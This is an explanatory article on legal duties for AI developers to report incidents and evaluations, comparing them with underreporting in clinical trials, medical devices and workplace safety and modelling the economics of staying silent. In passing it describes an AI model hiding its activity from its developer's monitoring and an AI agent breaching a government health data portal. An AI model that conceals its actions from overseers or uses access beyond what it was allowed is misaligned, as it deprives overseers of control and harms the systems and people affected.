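# Why AI companies fail to report incidents and evaluations they are required to disclose

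## What AI companies must report, to whom and by when

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to an authority or to the public, usually by a deadline. Drug makers, employers and publicly traded companies have had such duties for decades, but they are new for developers of artificial intelligence. The first binding rules for developers of the most capable models began to apply in the European Union in August 2025. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

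The laws require two kinds of document. An incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, or has acted outside its developer's control. An evaluation report is a published account of tests of a system's capabilities, risks or biases. Outsiders can more easily tell when an evaluation report is missing, because it is due when a company releases a model, which anybody can see. An incident report is due after something goes wrong, often on the company's own computers, so if the company says nothing, outsiders may not know that a report was due.

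A company that has filed nothing may have breached a legal duty to report, or it may have had no such duty. It may also have been accused of a breach that no court has ruled on. Telling these cases apart requires checking the wording of the statutes, some of which are narrower than press summaries suggest.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes the Act treats as sensitive, such as hiring. According to the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), it covers both serious incidents and "widespread infringements". This duty mostly concerns firms that sell finished products, and it takes effect as the Act's rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

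Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models and whose failures could spread across the EU. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article as requiring these providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

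"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The numbers come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a document that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) may sign or decline to sign. It gives signatories:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
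- ten days for a person's death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period begins when the company knows, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. The Code allows an exception for "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

The first report can be incomplete, but it must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and any recommendation to the authorities. The analysis of root causes can come later. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final version within 60 days.

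The Code's reporting requirements are much weaker for near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. It calls for data on near misses only when they form a pattern connected with an incident that did happen.

The Code that sets these deadlines is voluntary, as act legal points out, though the Commission accepts adherence to it as an adequate way of demonstrating compliance with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign must still report incidents under Article 55, but has no fixed deadline. To make filing easier, the Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal says it "remains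 to be seen" whether this principle will hold in practice.

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that failed to report between those dates still breached the Act. Article 101 of the Act, in the version adopted in 2024, also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

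The EU system gives the regulator more information about evaluations than it gives the public. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes how they assessed and reduced systemic risks, before they place a model on the market. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years in case the Office asks for it. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. No summary is required for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

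### California

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses two size thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but most of the heavier duties apply only to large ones.

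The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

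"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

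So only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. Legislators chose this limit in late amendments, which narrowed certain incident categories to events that actually result in harm, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is much shorter than the European one. It covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

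The public will not see these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027. An outsider can therefore find out whether a particular company reported a particular event only if the company or an official discloses it.

SB 53's evaluation duties are more visible, because a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to include only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify the redaction,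 and they can put everything in a system card, the document developers already tend to issue with a new model.

"Deploying" means making a model available to third parties, so companies don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

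California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident or publish a required document, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The clause sets no penalty for a frontier developer with revenues below $500 million, although that company has the same duty to report incidents.

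### New York and Illinois

The other two state laws copy California's definitions almost word for word, including the four kinds of critical safety incident, and differ mainly in their deadlines. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier developer has 72 hours to notify a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* described a stricter rule, in which the 72 hours run from the incident's occurrence.

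That second trigger may matter more than the shorter deadline. California's period starts when a company discovers a critical safety incident, and the company can argue that it hasn't discovered one until its lawyers decide whether the event qualifies. New York's wording weakens that argument because the facts can start the period before the company reaches a conclusion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses only the reasonable-belief trigger. It also gives companies 72 hours to notify both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

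New York and Illinois set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the reporting penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Engadget reported that New York's bill had maximums of $10 million and $30 million when it passed in June 2025.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. Large developers must commission one every year from 2028. The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports, but incident reporting is in a different part. An auditor would therefore review a company's written procedure for identifying incidents, but the act does not explicitly tell the auditor to check whether the company reported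 the incidents it found.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55(1)(c): serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (2024 text) | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | None for the Code itself; the Act's fines apply to the underlying duties | European Commission |
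| California: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if life is at risk | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| California: transparency report | The public | On or before deployment | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| California: internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
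| New York, from 1 January 2027: critical safety incidents | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if life is at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027: critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if life is at risk | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General |

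New York and Illinois also require transparency reports and internal-use summaries like California's, but companies there need the state's agreement to use any schedule other than a quarterly one.

### Where no AI-specific duty binds yet

The United States had no federal counterpart to these laws in mid-September 2026, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026). Some general rules can still apply to an AI incident. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing, with no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm, may have no clear obligation to tell the public. Members of Congress have introduced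 a bill that would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. All three state laws would let a developer satisfy their incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one.

Australia's plans are further along than Washington's, but it has not yet legislated. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". These would apply to companies including those that refuse independent checks of their models and those that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The announcement gave no deadline in hours or days and no amount for the penalties. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its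 own agencies, including one that asks agencies to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The review also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model.

The November plans were prompted by an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", but did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The plans create no duty until parliament passes legislation, and they could not make the earlier delay a breach of duty.

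### What the reports are for

The Australian case also shows why governments want these duties. For about three months, a company knew something about a government's computer system that the government did not. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, describes the general problem as an evidence dilemma. Rules written too early may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. Because frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, SB 53 relies on them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies some means of verifying the companies' claims.

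The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislators wrote in the bill's findings that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's findings make the same point in nearly the same words.

The state needs the report because the company knows more than it does, which also makes it hard for the state to notice when a report is missing. The statutes try to give the state other ways to learn about incidents. Members of the public can file incident reports in all three states. In Illinois, employees who work on incident risk get protection from retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Still, most of what an authority learns will depend on what happens inside the company.

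### From event to report

Before an authority receives a report, someone at the company has to notice the event and someone has to judge it reportable. The finding then has to go up to a person authorized to file, and that person has to send the report.

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer at a large frontier developer reads the logs of a model in ordinary internal use and finds that it has been hiding some of its activity from the company's monitoring. Nobody has been hurt. The engineer could easily have missed it, and then no reporting deadline would have started anywhere.

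The company must then judge whether the concealment has to be reported. In the three states, it is a critical safety incident only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which two careful people could interpret differently. Under the European Code, the same event probably counts as a near miss and needs no report of its own. An engineer is unlikely to settle such questions alone, so the finding goes to a manager, then perhaps to a safety team, lawyers and an executive, any of whom may ask for more investigation before deciding.

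If the facts on Monday already support a reasonable belief, the New York and Illinois reports are due by Thursday morning, 4 March. California's report, also counted from Monday, is due on 16 March. The reports go to four offices in three states, because Illinois requires two copies. Each state has its own reporting channel, so a company can file in one state and fail to file in another.

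## How often required reports go missing in other regulated fields

The AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to say how often a finding like that engineer's fails to reach the authorities. In several fields with older disclosure duties, researchers have measured underreporting, the gap between the reports organisations owed and the reports they filed.

Researchers can usually get the number of reports filed from the agency that received them, but the number due is much harder to establish because the agency has no record of reports that were never filed. Researchers therefore need independent evidence that an organisation owed a report. They have found it in a public registry of clinical trials and in census data on workplaces. For medical devices, they have had to rely on the dates in manufacturers' own reports, which can show that a report was late but not that one is missing.

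### Clinical trial results

If sponsors of clinical trials publish successful trials but hold back failed ones, doctors get too favourable a picture of a treatment. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, therefore requires sponsors of certain trials to post results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The deadline is one year after the "primary completion date", when the last participant has their final check for the trial's main outcome.

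For a decade nobody could measure compliance properly, because the Act left it unclear which trials it covered. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had reported results, and a 2015 study found that 13.4% had done so within a year, but both included trials that the law did not cover. The Final Rule, a regulation that took effect in 2017, solved most of this problem by using data fields in the registry to define which trials were covered. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

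*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked every trial on the registry as of 16 September 2019 against the reporting rule. Of the 316,342 trials, it excluded 294,817 that the rule did not cover, 16,650 whose deadline had not arrived and 666 with an official certificate of delay. That left 4,209 trials with results due.

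Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials, or 40.9%. They had submitted results late for another 964 and not at all for the remaining 1,523. The share on time had not improved since July 2018. The researchers checked whether results had reached the registry, but did not judge their quality. Some sponsors may have published the missing results in a journal, but that would not satisfy the law.

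The researchers concluded that 2,487 trials had breached the law. This was their judgment rather than a court's, but they made it cautiously. They left out trials when the registry lacked the data to show whether they were due, and they assumed the latest possible deadline when a completion date had no day of the month. The law also holds sponsors responsible for their registry entries, so a sponsor that looks overdue because it never corrected a date is still in breach.

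The US government had the worst record of any class of sponsor, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. Companies did better than universities and other sponsors outside industry and government, with about three times the odds of reporting on time after adjustment for other differences between the trials. Sponsors with the most registered trials had odds about 12 times those of the smallest sponsors. Odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is common, so this does not mean that large sponsors were 12 times as likely to comply. DeVito and colleagues think this pattern suggests that experience and good internal procedures help.

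Once a trial's results were overdue, however, they were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored the trial. Perhaps a larger share of companies' overdue results were withheld deliberately rather than overlooked, but registry data can't show motive.

A count of missing results can also be badly misleading if it ignores who had a legal duty to report. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 the universities had 1,468 trials without summary results on the US registry, all more than 395 days after completion. The researchers' tracking tool identified only four as subject to the US reporting law, and neither EU nor UK law required the universities to post the other 1,464 there. Not posting these results went against the World Health Organization's recommended practice but was lawful. Four was probably too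 low, however, because the tool did not yet account for a February 2020 US federal court ruling that the duty extended to older trials.

### Fines that the FDA did not impose

The Final Rule allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, which had risen with inflation to $12,103 by the time of the 2019 count. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019 if it had enforced the rule strictly. They found no fines and no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the rule. An FDA analyst had told them in May 2018 that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance "without having to resort to legal action". The agency said it concentrated on higher-risk trials, on sponsors with a pattern of non-compliance and on those that had also broken other rules.

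Campaigners later petitioned the FDA to impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its "pre-notices", the warnings it sends before a formal notice of noncompliance. Formal notices remained rare. Fierce Biotech counted eight noncompliance letters between 2021 and April 2026, according to tdefender's *Drugmakers Failing to Make Clinical Trial Results Public, FDA Says*.

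By the FDA's own count, published in April 2026, 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the reporting requirement had no results on the registry. The agency had messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, describing the messages as an extra chance to comply before it considered regulatory action. A spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* said that pre-notices, notices and fines could follow. An earlier trial had tested whether email reminders to researchers work.

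Reporting may have improved since 2019, when the comparable figure was 36.2%. But King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not say what period it had examined or how many of the studies concerned drugs and how many devices. Without those details, the two figures can't establish a trend. Even so, eight years after the first deadlines under the Final Rule, sponsors still owed results for more than a quarter of the trials that the FDA thought the law covered.

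The FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science still maintain a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance.

DeVito and colleagues suggest that the lack of enforcement may explain the poor compliance. Their data fit that explanation but can't test it, because the regulator wasn't enforcing the rules against any sponsor in the study.

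### Medical device reports

Anyone can calculate a clinical trial's reporting deadline from the registry, but medical device makers have to report problems, which arise unpredictably. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The reports go into a database called MAUDE.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date on which the manufacturer learned of the event, which each report should state, with the date on which the FDA received the report.

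Manufacturers met the deadline for 71% of reports, according to BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. They sent 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining reports, almost one in six, had missing or invalid dates.

The release opens with a larger claim, that manufacturers missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million reports. That total adds about 600,000 late reports to about 685,000 with no usable date, some of which may have arrived on time. The paper more carefully describes these reports as "not demonstrably submitted to the FDA within the regulatory deadline", as quoted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025). Manufacturers were late with about 16% of the reports that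 had usable dates.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Those manufacturers may not have had the highest rates of lateness, since a company that files many reports will also tend to file many late ones. But a few companies' practices can largely determine an industry's total number of late reports. Manufacturers were also late more often with reports on higher-risk devices. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of device and 6.9% for the lowest.

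Device manufacturers were demonstrably late with about 7% of reports of deaths, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. Drug makers showed the reverse pattern. A 2015 study described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* found that they missed a 15-day deadline for almost one in ten serious and unexpected events, and for a higher proportion when the patient had died. So we can't safely assume that companies in general report their worst events fastest, or slowest.

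The device researchers couldn't determine why manufacturers were late. They also had to trust the manufacturers' dates, and a company could enter a later one to look punctual. The biggest limitation is that the study includes only reports that manufacturers eventually filed. A death that a manufacturer learned of but never reported to the FDA does not appear in the figures. The study therefore measures lateness and missing content in filed reports, and its 71% on-time figure does not cover all reportable events.

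### Employers' injury summaries

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, requires certain employers to send it a yearly summary of the injuries and illnesses at each workplace. The rule covers workplaces with 20 to 249 employees in listed industries, such as manufacturing and nursing care, and those with 250 or more in any industry that must keep injury records. Employers have to complete the summary even if nobody was hurt, so a researcher can tell that one is due from the workplace's size and industry alone.

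The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated the national filing rate in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021). It used Census Bureau data to estimate how many workplaces met the filing criteria, then compared that total with the number of summaries OSHA had received, excluding those from workplaces with no duty to file. Employers had filed for 35% of about 451,000 workplaces for 2016, 42% for 2017 and 46% of about 459,000 for 2018.

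These estimates are rougher than the clinical trial figures because the Census Bureau counts employees in one week of March, while OSHA's rule depends on the highest number at any point in the year. GAO warned that nobody could determine legal compliance from the estimates alone. The estimates show how many summaries were missing, but not how many were filed late or which kinds of employer complied least.

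OSHA officials thought that some employers had never heard of the rule, some wrongly believed it didn't apply to them, some had technical problems and some didn't want to file. Confusion must explain some of the missing reports, because about a quarter of the data OSHA received covered workplaces that had no duty to report. Since the employers who filed that data misread the rule, it is likely that others misread it and wrongly concluded they were exempt.

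Employers with many injuries also have a reason not to file, because OSHA uses the summaries to choose which workplaces to inspect, and withholding one can make an inspection less likely. If employers respond to this incentive, the missing summaries will come disproportionately from dangerous workplaces, and the 46% that OSHA received will make conditions look better than they are.

OSHA did little to pursue the missing summaries. In 2019 it compared its records with a commercial business directory, identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed, and sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. It issued 255 citations for failure to file between December 2017 and September 2019. After GAO's audit, OSHA tripled the number of postcards and started a nationwide programme to find employers that hadn't filed. Citations rose from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022. GAO has since closed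 its recommendation and says more workplaces are filing, but it gives no new percentage.

### What the rates have in common

| Duty | What researchers counted | On time | Late | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial results, to September 2019 | 4,209 trials with results due | 40.9% | 22.9% | 36.2% |
| Medical device reports, September 2019 to December 2022 | 4,432,548 reports received | 71.0% | 13.5%, plus 15.5% without usable dates | Unknown |
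| Workplace injury summaries for 2018 | About 459,000 workplaces, estimated | 46%, including any filed late | Not separated | 54% |

Device makers appear the most punctual only because their row excludes reports they never filed. If DeVito and colleagues had also excluded missing reports, their on-time rate for trial sponsors would have been 64% instead of 41%. The tasks also differ. Sponsors have a year to prepare trial results, device makers have 30 days to report an event they may still be investigating, and employers prepare their summaries mostly by adding up a log they already keep.

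The trial and workplace figures show that compliance can stay very poor for years even when the duty is clear and the deadline is known. None of the figures shows that organisations in general hide about half of what they should report, because they come from US rules that researchers could study, and people tend to study rules they suspect are working badly.

### Why AI incidents have no such rate

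To calculate an equivalent rate for AI incidents, a researcher would need to know how many events companies had to report, and nobody outside the companies can count them. If California's first annual summary, due in January 2027, shows four critical safety incidents, developers might have reported 80% of five incidents or 10% of 40. The summary would look the same in either case. A summary showing no incidents could mean that none occurred or that developers didn't report them.

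Incidents that become public later, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, don't show how many go unreported, because there is no way to know what fraction of all incidents is ever discovered. Companies' voluntary disclosures don't provide a baseline either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It listed testing before release and the effects of models after release among the areas where the public lacks information. It also argued for adverse event reporting, partly because even perfectly designed safety policies could not prevent every serious harm.

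Even within OSHA, some missing reports are harder to count than others. Besides the yearly summaries, employers must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an overnight hospital stay within 24. The auditors estimated a compliance rate for the summaries but not for these urgent reports. Census data can show how many factories employ 100 people, but not how many had an amputation last year.

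Even with a complete list of AI events, someone would have to judge which ones met the states' definition of a critical safety incident to count how many reports were due. Researchers studying clinical trials had a milder version of this problem before the Final Rule, when they couldn't tell which trials the law covered. The AI laws have no set of public data fields that would show which events qualify, and researchers who checked employers' compliance with New York City's bias-audit law met a similar obstacle.

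Medical device reporting is the closest match for AI incident reporting. In both, the duty to report begins with an unpredictable event, the company usually has the best information about it, and the deadline depends on when the company learned of it. But device makers have less control over what others know. Patients are hurt in hospitals, where doctors and relatives can see that something went wrong, while a model may evade its developer's monitoring on a computer that only the developer's staff can access. If device makers file hundreds of thousands of reports late even when others can see the harm, we can't assume that AI developers' reports about events inside their own systems are complete.

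Some AI incidents already fall under the device rules. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 MAUDE reports on devices that use AI and found that many had blank entries or "no information" in important fields. It calls the missing data a significant concern, even setting aside whether manufacturers reported every event. These reports cover only products that the FDA regulates as medical devices, so they don't show whether frontier developers comply with the newer laws.

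The state agencies could at least measure lateness among the reports they receive, as the device researchers did. They would need to know when the developer discovered each incident. California's statute doesn't require reports to include that date, but the Office of Emergency Services could ask for it on its form. Because the individual reports are confidential, outsiders would still depend on the Office to do the calculation. There are so few large frontier developers that the result might mostly describe one or two companies, much as three manufacturers dominated the late device reports.

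Clinical trials are the better comparison for evaluation reports, which are due when a model is publicly released, so outsiders can tell when one is late. Sponsors failed to report more than a third of the trial results they owed, even though anyone could look up overdue trials online. This suggests that public visibility may not be enough to get AI companies to publish their evaluation reports.

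## The choice between reporting and silence as a calculation

A company that knows it owes a report can file it and accept the consequences, or stay silent and hope that nobody finds out. Economists treat this as a choice between a certain loss and a gamble. Gary Becker introduced this approach in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. He intended the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and white-collar crime.

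Becker argued that people who commit offences may differ from others in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives. The state can change those costs by changing the probability of conviction or the punishment. Becker expected an increase in either to reduce offences, though he allowed that the reduction might be negligible.

### When silence is cheaper

The same reasoning applies to a missing report, using four quantities:

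- B is the cost of reporting, such as legal fees, an official investigation, lost customers or a delayed product.
- q is the detection probability, the chance that an unreported event becomes known to the authority or the public.
- F is the fine for not reporting.
- R is the added loss of reputation if people learn that the company hid the event.

Suppose that exposure also brings B, because the authority investigates and customers leave just as they would have done after a report. A company that reports then pays B. A company that stays silent pays nothing if the event remains secret, and B + F + R if it comes out. The expected cost of silence is the second amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so silence is cheaper when

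q × (B + F + R) < B

Dividing both sides by the sum in brackets gives

q < B / (B + F + R)

The fraction on the right is the break-even detection probability. If the real chance of detection is lower, a company that cares only about expected cost will stay silent. A company that dislikes risk might still report when the chance is somewhat lower, because reporting replaces an uncertain cost with a known one.

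We can also use the formula to find how large a penalty must be to make reporting the better choice for the company. A company that stays silent saves B if the event remains hidden and loses an extra F + R if it comes out. If half of all hidden events come out, F + R must exceed B. If one in ten comes out, F + R must exceed nine times B, and if one in a hundred does, 99 times B.

### A worked example

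In this example, reporting an incident would cost a large frontier developer $50 million. For now, the example leaves out any extra damage to the developer's reputation from being caught hiding the incident. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the break-even probability of detection is 50/51, or about 98%, so silence is cheaper unless detection is almost certain. If the developer also owed reports in New York and Illinois, and each state imposed its maximum for a first violation, the fines would total $3 million and the break-even probability would be 94%. If the developer had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, and the break-even probability would fall to 50/650, or about 7.7%.

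The results depend heavily on the inputs:

| Cost of reporting (B) | Added loss of reputation (R) | Break-even with a $1 million fine | Break-even with a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0 | 83.3% | 0.8% |
| $50 million | 0 | 98.0% | 7.7% |
| $500 million | 0 | 99.8% | 45.5% |
| $50 million | $200 million | 19.9% | 5.9% |

When the fine is $1 million, as under California's law, almost all the deterrence comes from the risk to a company's reputation. A company that expects to lose $200 million in business if customers learn of a cover-up has a strong reason to report, and the fine barely adds to it. Without that expected loss, the company has little reason to report beyond a wish to obey the law.

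The break-even probability also rises with B, so a fixed fine does least to deter companies from hiding the incidents that would cost them most to report. But a death is usually harder to hide than a malfunction, so the worst incidents aren't necessarily the most likely to go unreported. The figures on late reports of deaths differ between device makers and drug makers, and they don't settle the question.

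Maximum fines overstate F if authorities rarely impose them. A company that sees only a one-in-ten chance of paying $600 million after exposure should enter $60 million in the formula, which raises the break-even probability from 7.7% to 45%. The FDA's record on clinical trials shows that companies can reasonably doubt they will be fined. If the law doesn't require a report at all, as with many near misses, F is zero and a company that stays silent risks only its reputation.

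Assuming that exposure imposes all of B overstates how strongly the law deters silence. A company might stay silent to avoid delaying a product launch, for example, and the product may have been on sale for a year by the time the event comes out. If exposure imposed none of the original $50 million, a company facing a $1 million fine and no loss of reputation would save $49 million by staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught.

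Confidentiality, by contrast, encourages reporting. California keeps incident reports out of the public record, so a company that reports may avoid most of the publicity it would get if a journalist found the story. Suppose that bad publicity accounted for $40 million of the $50 million. Confidential reporting would then cost only $10 million, while exposure would still cost $51 million, including the fine. The break-even probability would drop from 98% to about 20% with no change in the fine. The authority might therefore learn more, although the public would learn less.

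### Higher fines or better detection

Catching and convicting offenders takes police, investigators and courts, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state. Becker showed that if offenders respond only to the expected punishment, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few criminals but punished those they convicted severely.

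American AI laws leave little room for this approach. If an authority could discover only one hidden incident in 20, a company with reporting costs of $50 million would expect to lose less by staying silent unless the fine and loss of reputation together exceeded $950 million. No state's maximum fine is close to that, and even the $10 million maximum that California's legislators dropped would have left the break-even probability of discovery at 83%.

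Judges have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In Becker's model this is true only if offenders like taking risks. Certainty can also matter more in reporting decisions because a company that is caught bears the cost of the incident and the loss of reputation as well as the fine. In the California example, with a 5% chance of detection, silence has an expected cost of $2.55 million. Doubling the fine raises that to $2.6 million, but doubling the chance of detection raises it to $5.1 million. With a $600 million fine, the two changes have much more similar effects because the fine makes up most of what the company stands to lose.

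### Why silence should give a company away

The calculation so far assumes that silence harms the company only if someone discovers the event. But outsiders might treat the silence itself as a bad sign. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) illustrates this argument with a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller cannot lie but may say nothing.

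If a seller doesn't say how many apples are in a box, buyers can infer that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If the seller says "at least six", buyers can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers will therefore pay only for the smallest number consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best by stating the true number. Grossman found that this holds even when the seller has a monopoly and has never dealt with the buyers before.

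The same thing could happen with evaluation results. Suppose ten AI developers run a safety test and each gets a different whole-number score from 1 to 10. If outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average score of 5.5, those with scores of 6 or more will publish. The average among the remaining five is 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the lowest score is silent, and outsiders can infer its score.

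Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses what to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The regulator treats anything withheld as unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the firm does best by disclosing everything.

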